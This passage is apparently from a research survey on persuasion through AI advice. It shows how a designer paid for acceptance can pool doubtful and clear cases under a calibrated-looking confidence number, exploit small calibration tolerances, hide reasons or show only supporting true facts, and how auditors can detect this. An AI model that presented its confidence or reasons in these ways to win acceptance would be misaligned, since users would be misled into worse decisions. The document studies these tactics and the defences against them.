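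But the adjustment requires knowing what the user believes. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, study a designer who does not know this at the start. In one of their examples, a platform charges businesses for each token a language model processes. The platform has an internal estimate of whether the model can handle a request, and can either encourage the customer to continue or say that it cannot help. It earns more if the customer continues, whether or not the model can handle the request.

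Li and Lin's method first estimates the user's belief by binary search. The designer tries a policy, sees whether the user follows it, and uses the response to halve the range of beliefs she might hold. A user who realises this might reject good advice now to get better information later. The designer waits before acting on each response, so an impatient user gains little by misleading the designer. Li and Lin show that if the user cares as much about the future as the present, no learning method can guarantee that the designer's average loss disappears over time.

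Next, the designer builds in a margin, a step that Li and Lin call *robustification*. For each recommendation, the designer shifts the belief it produces slightly towards one at which the recommended action is strictly best. In the running example, pooling 25 doubtful cases instead of 30 shifts the belief about a tenth of the way from 0.80 towards 0.95, the belief for a case known to be clear. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024) applies an earlier version of the technique to any policy whose recommendations the receiver would follow under the estimated prior.

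Li and Lin prove that the loss from the margin is at most proportional to the error in the estimated belief, but this guarantee is weak for realistic errors. With the running example's numbers, it rules out a total loss only if the designer's estimate of the user's belief about the share of clear cases is within about 0.2 percentage points. The direct calculation above is more encouraging, since allowing for an error of 2 percentage points lowered acceptance by only 2.4 points.

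A designer may also have to plan without knowing how often the AI is right. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), the prosecutor does not know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40% of them. If earlier prosecutors were as persuasive as possible, just 20% of defendants are guilty. If they tried to avoid convictions, the figure could be as high as 70%. The cautious plan is to assume 20% and recommend convicting all the guilty and a quarter of the innocent. This guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40%. If 30% of defendants are in fact guilty, the rate is 47.5%, compared with the 60% she could get if she knew.

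This cautious plan does not carry over to confidence on a scale. Rosenthal shows that with two actions and more than two possible states, there is no single worst-case prior that a designer can plan for, and no policy is guaranteed to match the rate seen in the past. A margin for error also depends on users interpreting explanations correctly. Guo and Spiess show that a policy designed for sophisticated users can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones, even when the designer shares their goals.

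### Users with their own information

Users can also differ in what they know about the case. A doctor who has looked at a scan already has an impression before she sees the AI's explanation. In the full version of Guo and Shmaya's shop example, the customer forms a favourable or unfavourable impression of the product, and the chance of a favourable one equals the product's quality. A customer with a favourable impression is easier to persuade.

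The shop's best policy again groups the best products with some of the worst. In a numerical solution of the example, the shop gives its strongest endorsement to products with quality between about 0.66 and 0.88, and every customer who sees it buys. A weaker endorsement covers products with quality from about 0.45 to 0.66 and those above 0.88, which only customers with a favourable impression buy. Total sales are about 45%, compared with 41% for the best single cut-off and 25% under full disclosure.

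The very best products go in the weaker group because the two kinds of customer differ in how likely they think such products are. At a quality of 0.95, a favourable impression is 19 times as likely as an unfavourable one. Customers with an unfavourable impression think such products unlikely, so removing these products from the strong endorsement does little to put those customers off. Customers with a favourable impression think them much more likely, so including them in the weaker group makes those customers willing to buy many mediocre products too. Guo and Shmaya compare this to research on advertising, in which advertisements for the best and worst products tend to leave out product details, while those for middling products include them.

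For AI advice, the equivalent would be to give a persuasive explanation for fairly certain recommendations and a noncommittal one for both the most certain and the less certain ones, so that users decide those cases from their own impressions. This benefits the designer only if those impressions are accurate enough. Guo and Shmaya prove, for a family of similar examples, that when the user's information is poor, the designer does better with a single cut-off that persuades everyone.

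They also find that the designer gains nothing by tailoring explanations to the impressions users report, which extends the earlier result about private thresholds. Both results assume that the user can only accept or reject. Kolotilin and colleagues show that theirs fails when there are more than two actions, for example if a programmer can also edit a suggestion before using it. *Optimal disclosure of information* (2023) likewise finds that the nested pattern in the shop example, with the strongest endorsement in the middle, may not be optimal when there are more than two actions.

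Better private information does not always protect the user. In *Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2018), more precise information can fail to raise the receiver's expected payoff, because the sender responds by changing what to disclose.

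## Why calibrated confidence displays can still hide doubt

An obvious safeguard against pooling is to make the designer show a number instead of an explanation, and to check the number against results. The usual check is calibration, which means that the AI should be right 80% of the time when the display shows "80%", and likewise for every other number.

The designer's best policy in the running example passes this check. Suppose the display shows "80%" on all 40 clear cases and 30 of the doubtful ones, and "60%" on the other 30. The AI is right in 56 of the 70 cases marked "80%" and in 18 of the 30 marked "60%", so both numbers exactly match its accuracy. But of the 70 cases marked "80%", 40 have a true confidence of 0.95 and 30 have 0.60, so none has a true confidence of 0.80.

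Here are three displays for the same 100 cases, all perfectly calibrated. The user gets 80% right on her own.

| Display | Accepted per 100 | User's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "74%" on every case | 0 | 0.80 |
| "80%" on 70 cases, "60%" on 30 | 70 | 0.80 |
| "95%" on 40 cases, "60%" on 60 | 40 | 0.86 |

Researchers mostly judge language models' confidence by calibration, although *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that showing the same number for every answer can satisfy it perfectly. A designer can turn any explanation policy into a calibrated display by working out how often the AI is right under each explanation and showing that number instead. In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sender can produce a given distribution of beliefs by committing to a policy if and only if some perfectly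 calibrated predictor produces the same distribution of numbers. A calibrated display can therefore group doubtful and clear cases under one number in any way, as long as that number matches how often the AI is right across the group.

Recalibration can't separate doubtful answers from clear ones that have the same confidence score, because it changes the score for all of them together. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. The model is right 80% of the time, and all its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, yet anyone who could pick out the time-conversion questions could predict every mistake.

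A stricter measure, the Brier score, does penalise pooling. It is the average squared difference between the displayed probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. In the running example, it is 0.163 under full disclosure and 0.184 under the designer's best policy. But an outsider who sees only 0.184 cannot tell whether the cases are hard or the display is hiding doubt. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) separates these two sources of error. In the example, 0.163 of the score is uncertainty that no display could remove, and the remaining 0.021 is *grouping loss*, which comes from giving the same number to cases with different true probabilities. The paper reports grouping loss in widely used vision and language networks, notably on data unlike the training data.

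Pooling also shows up when someone sorts the cases by difficulty. The pooled "80%" overstates the AI's chances of being right by 20 percentage points in the doubtful cases and understates them by 15 in the clear ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in commercially available models, which were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. But a model that judges difficulty badly would also produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence that anyone pooled the cases deliberately.

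### Users who only check the record

Many real users could check a track record, though few could know the explanation policy and reason from it. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who issues a forecast in every period to a receiver who knows nothing about the process being forecast or the expert's strategy. The receiver compares past forecasts with outcomes. If the record is close enough to calibrated, he accepts the new forecast as stated. Otherwise he ignores it, and the expert incurs a penalty.

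In one example, each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Another forecaster blurs these to 60% and 40%. Over the example's ten days, it rains on three of the five days with a 60% forecast and two of the five with a 40% forecast, so the blurred forecasts pass the calibration test, as the honest ones do. A forecaster who says 100% after a rainy day and 0% after a dry one fails the test.

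Jain and Perchet prove that if the penalty is large enough, the expert's best long-run payoff equals the best she could get in Bayesian persuasion. The test takes the place of commitment, because a designer who marked extra doubtful cases "80%" would push that group's success rate below 80%, and the drop would be visible in the record. So the designer in the running example could get 70% acceptance from users who have never heard of the policy.

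A calibrated record doesn't prove that the forecaster knows much. Jain and Perchet draw on an older result that someone who knows nothing about the process being forecast can still produce calibrated forecasts, whatever happens. An informed expert, by contrast, can use her knowledge to choose which cases get the same forecast.

### What a small calibration error is worth

No real check can demand perfect calibration, because even an honest display will miss slightly on a finite number of cases. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, ask how a designer would exploit the tolerance. In their model, the designer knows the true probability in each case and shows the user a number. The user sees nothing else, believes the number and chooses the action that is best if it is true. If *p* is the number shown and κ(*p*) is how often the AI is right when the display shows it, the calibration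 error is

E|κ(p) − p|

which is the average gap between the two, weighted by how often each number appears. The designer may use any display whose error stays within a fixed budget ε.

With a budget of zero, the problem becomes ordinary Bayesian persuasion again. Each number must equal the AI's actual success rate in the cases where the display shows it. A rational user who knew the policy would form the same belief, so trusting the display and applying Bayes' rule lead to the same decision. The designer can then choose only which cases to pool under the same number.

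If the display is allowed an average calibration error of 0.02, the designer can mark 40 doubtful cases "80%" instead of 30. Of the 80 cases with that number, 38 + 24 = 62 are right, or 77.5%. The display therefore overstates accuracy by 0.025 in 80% of cases, which gives an average error of exactly 0.02. Acceptance rises from 70% to 80%. The user gets 62 cases right by accepting and 16 of the remaining 20 right by herself, for a total of 78, which is worse than the 80 she would get with no AI.

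In general, Feng and Tang's solution for a user who can only accept or reject adds the budget to the top of the earlier formula, so that the share of doubtful cases pooled is

q = min(1, (a(h − t) + ε) / ((1 − a)(t − l)))

| Calibration-error budget | Doubtful cases marked "80%" | Acceptance | Right among those accepted | User's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70% | 0.800 | 0.80 |
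| 0.01 | 35 | 75% | 0.787 | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 80% | 0.775 | 0.78 |
| 0.04 | 50 | 90% | 0.756 | 0.76 |
| 0.06 | 60 | 100% | 0.740 | 0.74 |

For each 0.01 of calibration error, the designer gains five percentage points of acceptance and the user loses one point of accuracy. The designer gains more than the user loses because a doubtful case is only 0.20 below the threshold, so a little overstatement is enough to get many cases accepted.

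All of this depends on the user believing the display. A user who knew the policy would work out that "80%" meant 77.5% and reject all 80 cases. But a user would have trouble discovering this from the record, because she would need more than 1,000 cases marked "80%" to distinguish a shortfall of 2.5 points from chance at two standard errors.

When users have more than two options, the designer may want to distort both high and low probabilities. Feng and Tang prove that, if the designer's payoff depends only on what the user does, at least one optimal display overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is exact in between. This places the allowed error where each unit adds most to the designer's payoff. For example, a broker who earns a commission when a client is sure enough that a share will rise to buy it, or sure enough that it will fall to sell it, would like to overstate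 high probabilities of a rise and understate low ones. A designer who only wants acceptance gains nothing from understatement, so that designer's display is wrong only at the top of the scale.

A tighter budget doesn't always protect the user. Feng and Tang construct a counterexample in which the user has four possible actions, one of which has a very high payoff but only makes sense if the outcome is certain. With a budget of zero, the designer pools the certain cases with merely likely ones, and the user's average payoff is 0. With a budget of 0.05, the designer does better by separating out the certain cases, and the user's payoff rises to about 2.2. With any larger budget, the display also labels some uncertain cases as certain, and the user loses all of that gain and far more. The example is somewhat contrived, and nothing like it can happen in the running example, where the user loses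 steadily as the budget grows.

### Calibrating to the user's decision

Full calibration checks every number separately. *Decision calibration*, the standard Tang and colleagues use, checks only whether the numbers are right on average across the cases where they lead the user to take a given action. For a user who accepts or rejects, the average number shown in the cases she accepts must match how often the AI is right in those cases, and the same must hold for the cases she rejects.

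This is a weaker requirement. Suppose the display marked 20 of the 40 clear cases, picked at random, "90%" and the other 20 "100%". Both numbers would be wrong, since the AI is right 95% of the time in each group. But the displayed numbers average 95%, and the user accepts in either case, as she should.

In return, users get a guarantee known as *no swap regret*. A user who follows the display could not do better on average with a rule such as "whenever the display would make me accept, reject instead". If the display is slightly off, she can gain from such a rule at most in proportion to the error. With the 0.02 budget, she would gain 2 right answers per 100 by rejecting everything marked "80%", while Tang and colleagues' bound allows up to 8. The guarantee can cover many users with different payoffs at once, and none of them would gain by acting as though they had someone else's payoffs.

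The pooled display fully meets this standard. If the user rejected all 70 cases marked "80%", she would get 56 of them right, the same number as by accepting them. But the guarantee covers only comparisons with people who treat those 70 cases alike, not with the 86% she could reach if she could tell them apart.

Tang and colleagues also show how a sender could learn such a predictor from past data without knowing the probabilities. In each round, their algorithm searches a class of candidate predictors and picks the one that gives the sender the highest payoff after subtracting penalties for calibration errors. It then raises the penalties on the checks that candidate fails worst. After many rounds, the sender picks one of the chosen candidates at random for each case. With enough data, the sender's payoff comes close to the best that any decision-calibrated mixture of the candidates could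 achieve. With a single user, it also matches the payoff of a sender who knows the probabilities but is limited to the same candidates.

The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. It does not depend on how many different cases could arise, which matters for an AI adviser that may never see the same case twice. However, halving the permitted error multiplies the data required by 16.

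The paper's examples are benign, such as a government agency that issues climate forecasts to guide farmers' choice of crops. But the algorithm works for any payoff the sender chooses, including acceptance. A company that trained its confidence display to maximise acceptance, subject to a calibration check, could therefore end up with something like the pooled display even if nobody there had thought of pooling.

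### Measuring what the display leaves out

A test for pooling has to compare the display with the information the AI system had. A rational user who sees the pooled display is right 80% of the time, but she would be right 86% of the time if she could see the raw confidence. The difference of 6 percentage points is the value to her of the information the designer withheld.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalises this comparison for someone who can keep her own answer or take the AI's. The *rational baseline* is the best she could do by always taking the same side. Here that means always keeping her own answer, which scores 0.80, since the AI alone is right only 74% of the time. The *rational benchmark* is the best she could do by using the available information perfectly in each case. It is 0.06 above the baseline if she sees the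 raw confidence, and equal to the baseline if she sees the pooled display.

The choice of benchmark also determines whether the user is blamed for the loss. Guo and colleagues split a person's shortfall into the loss from accepting too often or too rarely and the loss from accepting the wrong cases. The user in the running example made no mistake given the display she saw. But a benchmark based on the raw confidence would have her accept 40 cases instead of 70, and her entire loss would count as over-reliance because nobody who had to accept 70 could have chosen them better.

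The same idea extends to any kind of information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of information V as R(V) − R(∅), where R(V) is the average payoff of a rational person who sees V, and ∅ means no information. The pooling test is then R(confidence) − R(display). The paper also measures how much V would add to decisions D that people have already made, as R(D ∪ V) − R(D). An auditor could use this second measure without a copy of the display. The user's acceptance of a case reveals only that the AI had an 80% chance of being right, so adding the raw confidence again raises the achievable success rate from 0.80 to 0.86.

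Measuring the loss in decisions has an advantage over measuring grouping loss, because some pooling is harmless. Suppose half of the clear cases really had a confidence of 0.92 and half 0.98, and the display read "95%" for all of them. The grouping loss would be positive, but the user would lose nothing, because she would accept all of these cases anyway. Dey and colleagues likewise found, in tests on language models, that a confidence score with a lower squared error did not necessarily lead to better decisions about which answers to review.

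The value depends on the user's payoffs, which an auditor may not know. The 2025 paper's remedy is to repeat the calculation for a range of payoffs. For the pooled display, the gap is 0.03 at a user threshold of 0.70, 0.06 at 0.80, 0.04 at 0.85 and 0.02 at 0.90. It peaks at 0.80 because the display shows that number for the mixed group, and any display with such a group would have a peak at the group's number. An auditor should be suspicious if the peak falls right at the threshold of the product's real users.

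### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor cannot calculate the gap from the displayed numbers and the results alone, because they look the same whether "80%" covers one kind of case or two. The auditor also needs the AI's raw confidence for the same cases and a record of how the user would have done alone. That record is easy to forget, because a user who accepts the AI's answer usually doesn't record her own. In the experiments that Guo and colleagues' 2024 framework is meant for, people answer each question before they see the AI's advice.

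An auditor with those records can run the test quickly. Among the 70 cases marked "80%", the AI is right in 38 of the 40 clear ones and 18 of the 30 doubtful ones, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. But the audit will find nothing wrong if the raw confidence supplied by the designer already groups clear and doubtful cases together. An auditor with access to the model's internal activations could avoid this by training her own classifiers on them, as Sarfati and colleagues did.

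An auditor who can get neither can still find part of the gap by looking at the cases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that splitting a group by its visible features gives a lower bound on its grouping loss. Say the cases are medical scans, and half of the 70 marked "80%" are sharp. Clear cases make up 30 of the 35 sharp scans and 10 of the 35 blurred ones. The AI is right on 90% of the sharp scans and 70% of the blurred ones. A user who knew this would accept the AI's answers only on the sharp scans and get 83.5% right overall, so the auditor has found more than half of the missing 6 points. Dey and colleagues' audit automates the search by testing whether the display's errors follow any pattern within a family of features fixed in advance. It needs cases with known answers, and it can miss patterns outside that family.

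Using the display with a different population can also expose pooling, because a pooled display is calibrated only for a particular mix of cases. If a second hospital had 20% clear cases instead of 40%, and the display followed the same policy, "80%" would be right only about 72% of the time. Under full disclosure, "95%" and "60%" would both stay accurate, as long as the AI's underlying confidence did.

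Ordinary explanations also leave out a great deal, so a gap does not prove intent. In their work on explanations as a means to an end, discussed earlier, Guo and colleagues estimated how much a perfect reader could gain from chest X-rays and other patient data when making a medical decision. Four common kinds of explanation, including highlighted features and similar past cases, each conveyed only a small part of that information. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, found something similar when people tried to spot faked videos. For people working alone, a flickering face was the clue with the most unused value, and the AI already used it well. Showing people the AI's prediction as a bare probability reduced the unused value but still left them well short of the AI.

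## Hiding the AI's reasons, and when this helps users

Besides pooling cases that differ in how sure the AI is, a designer can pool cases that differ in why the AI disagrees with the user, by showing the recommendation without the reasons. In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li and colleagues show that hiding the reasons can increase acceptance and, under some conditions, also makes decisions more accurate.

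### Missed facts and different judgments

Their main example is a doctor who examines a scan, forms an initial view and then sees the AI's recommendation. The scan has two features, either of which may look abnormal. One, the critical feature, shows whether the patient is ill, and the other is noise. The doctor and the AI each need two skills. *Attention* is the chance of detecting an abnormality that is there. Both can miss one, but neither ever sees one that is not there. *Comprehension* is the chance of correctly identifying the critical feature, since neither knows for certain which one it is.

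Suppose the doctor thinks the patient is healthy and the AI recommends a diagnosis of illness. The doctor must have seen nothing abnormal in the feature she considers critical. The disagreement is an *attention difference* if the AI detected an abnormality in that feature, and a *comprehension difference* if the AI also found nothing there and based its recommendation on the other feature.

If the AI shows its reasons, the doctor can tell whether they disagree because of a difference in attention or in comprehension. An attention difference always changes her mind, however skilled she is, because it proves that she missed something. When the difference is in comprehension, she has only the AI's judgment to weigh against her own, and she defers if her comprehension is at or below a cut-off that rises with the AI's comprehension. Li and colleagues think this may explain why radiologists in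 one study relied on AI more for lung cancer, where the hard part is spotting the nodule, than for breast cancer, where the hard part is interpreting what they see.

### The averaging and attribution effects

If the AI shows only its recommendation, the doctor has to work out how likely each kind of disagreement is. Her belief that the patient is ill is then a weighted average:

P(ill) = P(attention) × P(ill | attention) + P(comprehension) × P(ill | comprehension)

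The average can be high enough to change her mind even when a comprehension difference alone would not. Li and colleagues call this the *averaging effect*. It works like the prosecutor's "guilty" result, and attention differences correspond to the guilty defendants.

In an invented example, an expert and an AI answer the same yes-or-no questions and sometimes disagree. In 30% of their disagreements, she has missed something, and the AI is right with probability 0.9. In the other 70%, the two weigh the same facts differently, and the AI is right with probability 0.4. Her threshold for accepting the AI's answer is a 0.5 probability that it is right.

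| | Recommendations accepted | Expert's accuracy in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 0.45 |
| Reasons hidden | 100% | 0.55 |
| Reasons shown | 30% | 0.69 |

With the reasons hidden, she accepts every answer, because the AI is right 0.27 + 0.28 = 55% of the time. With the reasons shown, she accepts the AI's answer in the 30% of cases where the reasons are persuasive and keeps her own in the rest, where she is right 60% of the time. Her accuracy is then 0.27 + 0.42 = 69%. Hiding the reasons more than triples acceptance and lowers her accuracy by 14 points. She still does better than with no AI, because she gains more by accepting its answers in the persuasive cases than she loses by accepting them in all the unpersuasive ones.

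The weights in the average depend on the expert. An expert who often overlooks things has more reason to suspect that she has done so again, so a bare recommendation is more likely to sway her (the *attribution effect*). A more careful colleague might have missed something in only 15% of her disagreements with the AI. For her, the average is 0.475, so she rejects every recommendation that comes without reasons. With reasons, she would accept 15% of them. In this example, if oversights make up less than a fifth of an expert's disagreements with the AI, hiding the reasons makes her accept fewer recommendations.

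Hiding the AI's reasons can affect only a small range of people. In Li and colleagues' formulas, with the numbers they use for one of their graphs, a doctor who detects 82% of abnormalities yields to a comprehension difference if her comprehension is at most 0.79, and to a bare recommendation if it is at most 0.85. If she detected only half of all abnormalities, the cut-offs would be 0.80 and 0.94, so hiding the reasons would matter for many more doctors. The ranking reverses for the most skilled doctors, who discount a bare recommendation but still change their minds when the AI points to something they missed.

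### When hiding reasons persuades less

The averaging effect depends on the kind of mistakes people and AI systems make. If both sometimes raised false alarms but never overlooked anything, an abnormality that only the AI reported would be weak evidence. Attention differences would then be the less persuasive kind, and hiding the reasons would make the AI less persuasive. Li and colleagues show that their result still holds when false alarms occur at a low rate.

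The effect of hiding the reasons also depends on which way the AI disagrees. When the doctor suspects illness and the AI recommends the all-clear, only a comprehension difference can persuade her, because she has seen a real abnormality and isn't swayed by the AI having overlooked it. With the graph's numbers, such a difference persuades her if her comprehension is below 0.76 and she has seen nothing abnormal in the other feature. With the reasons hidden, that cut-off falls to 0.71. Hiding the reasons therefore wins over more doctors when the AI flags illness and fewer when it recommends the all-clear.

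Hiding the AI's reasons can also do harm when the doctor and the AI agree. Suppose both conclude that the patient is healthy, but the AI has detected an abnormality in the feature the doctor considers critical and dismissed it as noise. Seeing only that the AI agrees with her gives her no reason to look again, but if she also saw the AI's reasons and understood them well enough, she would change her diagnosis and be right more often.

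An expert who uses information well and cares only about being right cannot do worse by seeing more of it. Hiding the AI's reasons can therefore help only when an expert uses information poorly or also cares about something else, such as her reputation.

### Experts who fear looking weak

Suppose strong doctors always know which feature is critical, while weak doctors are worse at picking it than the AI. An evaluator, such as a hospital manager, watches how each doctor responds to the AI, and the doctors care only about seeming strong. When the AI's reasons are visible and the dispute is about comprehension, a strong doctor rightly keeps her own view. A weak doctor would do better to follow the AI, but that would reveal her weakness, so she keeps her own view too.

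When the AI's reasons are hidden, even the strong doctor follows the AI if the averaging effect is large enough, since she may have missed something. Following it then no longer makes a doctor look weak, so the weaker doctor can do so safely. The evaluator is not fooled whether the reasons are shown or hidden. When they are hidden, both kinds of doctor act alike, so the evaluator cannot tell from their behaviour who is strong.

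We can add a weaker expert to the invented example. When she and the AI weigh the same facts differently, the AI is right with probability 0.7, compared with 0.4 when it disagrees in this way with the strong expert.

| | Strong expert's accuracy | Weaker expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons shown, reputation at stake | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Reasons hidden | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Reasons shown, no worry about reputation | 0.69 | 0.76 |

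Hiding the reasons lowers the strong expert's accuracy by 14 points and raises the weaker one's by 28, so average accuracy rises if fewer than two thirds of the experts are strong. Li and colleagues prove that such a cut-off always exists in their model.

The argument holds only if a recommendation with its reasons hidden persuades even the best experts. This condition is demanding because the model gives these experts perfect comprehension. If they detect 82% of abnormalities, the AI must pick the critical feature at least 94% of the time, whereas the graph is based on 77.5%. Li and colleagues note that the condition is less demanding if the best experts are fallible. Weaker experts must also be able to imitate strong ones. If audits or documentation requirements make that difficult, a strong expert can prove her ability by resisting the AI, and hiding the reasons may no longer improve accuracy.

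The last row of the table points to a better remedy, removing the worry while keeping the reasons. One way to do this is to let the evaluator find out afterwards whether each decision was right. Li and colleagues show that, with the reasons visible, this never lowers accuracy and may raise it, though hiding the reasons can still lead to higher accuracy if experts care enough about their reputations.

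Another way is to let experts consult the AI in private, so that the evaluator sees only the final decision. A weaker doctor then only has to diagnose illness as often as a strong one would. She still makes some decisions to impress the evaluator, but she can choose the cases where this does least damage. Li and colleagues prove that private consultation improves accuracy if the two features are equally likely to be abnormal. But privacy isn't always possible, and they mention a Texas law that requires health practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

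There is good evidence that people worry about how their use of AI looks. In Almog's field experiment, described earlier, freelancers followed the AI less when an evaluator could see how often they switched to its answers. They mainly feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment, and the fear had some basis. When Almog rehired some of the freelancers to rate other workers, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on the accuracy of the worker they were paired with. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew about their strong track records did not help.

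Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found a similar effect when pay did not depend on the impression people made. He told half of 220 participants that he would go over their use of the AI in a short video call. Those participants switched to the AI's answers 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

Both experiments varied who could see the use of AI. In both, the AI recommended a category for each picture without showing reasons, and people still worried about their image. This suggests that hiding the reasons is often not enough. It doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because their remedy works only if the best experts follow the AI too.

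### The incentive to look again

An expert who disagrees with an AI can sometimes gather more evidence, for instance by ordering another test. Li and colleagues show that hiding the AI's reasons can make her more willing to do so. If she sees the reasons, she can tell when more evidence would be less valuable, and she doesn't gather it in those cases. If she doesn't see them, she has to rely on the average value of more evidence, which may be high enough to justify gathering it every time.

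In another invented example, a second look takes effort, so an expert looks again only if she expects it to raise her chance of being right by more than 0.06. A second look raises that chance by 0.10 when she and the AI treat the same feature as critical and by 0.04 when they don't, and the two situations are equally common. If she sees the AI's reasons, she looks again only in the first situation, and her accuracy rises by 0.05 on average. If she doesn't see them, she expects an average gain of 0.07, so she always looks again, and her accuracy rises by that amount.

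But the expert herself is worse off with the reasons hidden. After subtracting the effort of looking, she gains 0.01 per case, compared with 0.02 when they are shown. Hiding them benefits people who care about her accuracy but don't bear the effort, such as her patients. The result also depends on how much effort looking takes. If the effort were 0.08, an expert without the reasons would never look, and hiding them would reduce her accuracy.

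Li and colleagues establish this result only through an example with a moderate cost and an AI that detects no abnormalities, though they add that the logic extends to an AI that detects very few. The example shows that the effect is possible, but it is little evidence of how an AI that is good at detecting abnormalities would affect an expert's effort.

### Users who underrate the AI

A simpler argument for pooling is that many people use AI advice too little. Almog cites a study by Angelova and colleagues of a pretrial court, in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

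Suppose the user in the running example believes she gets 80% of cases right on her own, and so acts on a threshold of 0.80, but actually gets only 55% right. She should accept every recommendation, since even the doubtful ones are right 60% of the time.

| Policy | Accepted per 100 | User's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 40 | 0.71 |
| Designer's best policy | 70 | 0.725 |
| She learns her true success rate | 100 | 0.74 |

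Under full disclosure, she gets 38 cases right by accepting the AI's recommendation and 33 of the other 60 right by deciding herself. Pooling leads her to accept 30 doubtful recommendations as well. The AI is 5 percentage points more likely than she is to be right on each of these, so she gets 1.5 more right answers per 100 cases. The designer's self-interested policy therefore helps her, but less than showing her how well she does alone would.

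This argument works only if she is worse than the AI even in the AI's doubtful cases. Overrating herself isn't enough. If she really got 65% right, she would still be overrating herself by 15 points, but pooling would lower her success rate from 77% to 75.5%.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, went beyond pooling and overstated the AI's confidence. They used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people use AI advice, then adjusted the displayed confidence to improve people's final answers. In tests on four tasks with hundreds of participants, they found that overstating the AI's confidence could improve those answers. In the running example, marking every case "80%" would bring the user who really gets 55% right up to 0.74, but it would harm one who really gets 80% right.

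A designer who profits when users accept the AI's advice has an interest in believing that users underrate the AI. Records of the decisions users make without the AI can show whether they do.

Low trust can also protect people from *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. If a doctor and an AI both rely on the same shadow on a scan, she may treat the AI's view as an independent opinion and count the shadow twice. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who makes this mistake still benefits from AI advice if the two share little evidence. If they share a moderate amount and the AI is weak, she does better without the advice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds that some distrust can help in such cases by offsetting the double counting. Greater acceptance of the advice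 would then lead to more mistakes. Hiding the AI's reasons could make the problem worse, since a doctor who can see that the AI relied on the same shadow might notice the overlap.

### Choosing which true facts to show

A designer can highlight a few true features of a case, as in the work of Guo and Spiess, instead of showing all the reasons or none. The effect depends on whether the user is naive or sophisticated enough to ask why she is seeing those features.

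Guo and Spiess's designer wants to help the user. Suppose instead that the designer only wants the user to accept the recommendations. Suppose also that two facts bear on each recommendation in the running example, and the screen has room for only one. In the 40 clear cases, both facts support the recommendation. In 30 of the doubtful cases, only the first fact supports it, and in the other 30, only the second does.

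| Fact the designer shows | Naive user accepts | Sophisticated user accepts |
|---|---|---|
| One that counts against the recommendation, if there is one | 40 | 40 |
| Always the first | 70 | 70 |
| Always a supporting one, picked at random if both are | 100 | 0 |

The first fact supports the recommendation in all 40 clear cases and 30 doubtful ones. The designer's best policy produces the same mix, in which the recommendation is right 80% of the time, so always showing that fact gets the same acceptance. If the designer instead shows whichever fact supports the recommendation, a naive user still thinks it has an 80% chance of being right and accepts all 100 recommendations, although only 74 are right. A sophisticated user realises that she would have seen a supporting fact either way, so she rejects them all. A rule that permits only true statements therefore does very little to protect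 naive users.

Even a designer who wants to help the user has to know whether that user is sophisticated or naive. In one of Guo and Spiess's examples, a minor feature is either 0 or 1 and a major one is either 0 or some large odd number, say 9. All four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm shows the minor feature if the two add up to an odd number, and the major one otherwise. A sophisticated user can always work out the hidden value from this rule. If she sees that the minor feature is 1, for example, she knows that the major one is 0. Half the time, a naive user sees only the minor feature and has to guess the major one. Her average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the major feature.

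Finding the best policy for sophisticated users is also NP-hard, even when every feature is a yes or no and the algorithm may show only one. For naive users, a computer can try every permitted set of features for each case, which is practical when the algorithm may show only a few. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive users.

Showing such users less is sometimes better, even when the designer wants to help them. Suppose a house is equally likely to have damp, subsidence or neither, and never has both. If the house is sound and a naive buyer learns only that it has no damp, her estimate of the chance of subsidence rises from one third to one half, and the total squared error of her estimates for the two faults rises from 2/9 to 1/4. A sophisticated buyer who knew that the algorithm mentions any fault it finds would conclude from its silence about subsidence that the house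 was sound.

Guo and Spiess found the same pattern in a simulation with survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated naive user estimated each home's price and other characteristics from the features the algorithm showed. Errors were scaled so that 1 is the error with no information. The error was 0.39 when the algorithm showed the same ten features for every home, 0.16 when it chose ten features separately for each home, and 0.24 when it showed all 43 features other than the price. The error was lowest, at 0.13, when the algorithm stopped adding features once another would have made the estimates worse, typically after about 25.

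With three features per home, a sophisticated simulated user, who also drew conclusions from the algorithm's choices, had a lower error than the naive one on artificial data (0.23 against 0.27) but a slightly higher error on the real homes (0.26 against 0.25). Guo and Spiess attribute the higher error to differences between the real homes and the statistical model she used to draw her conclusions.

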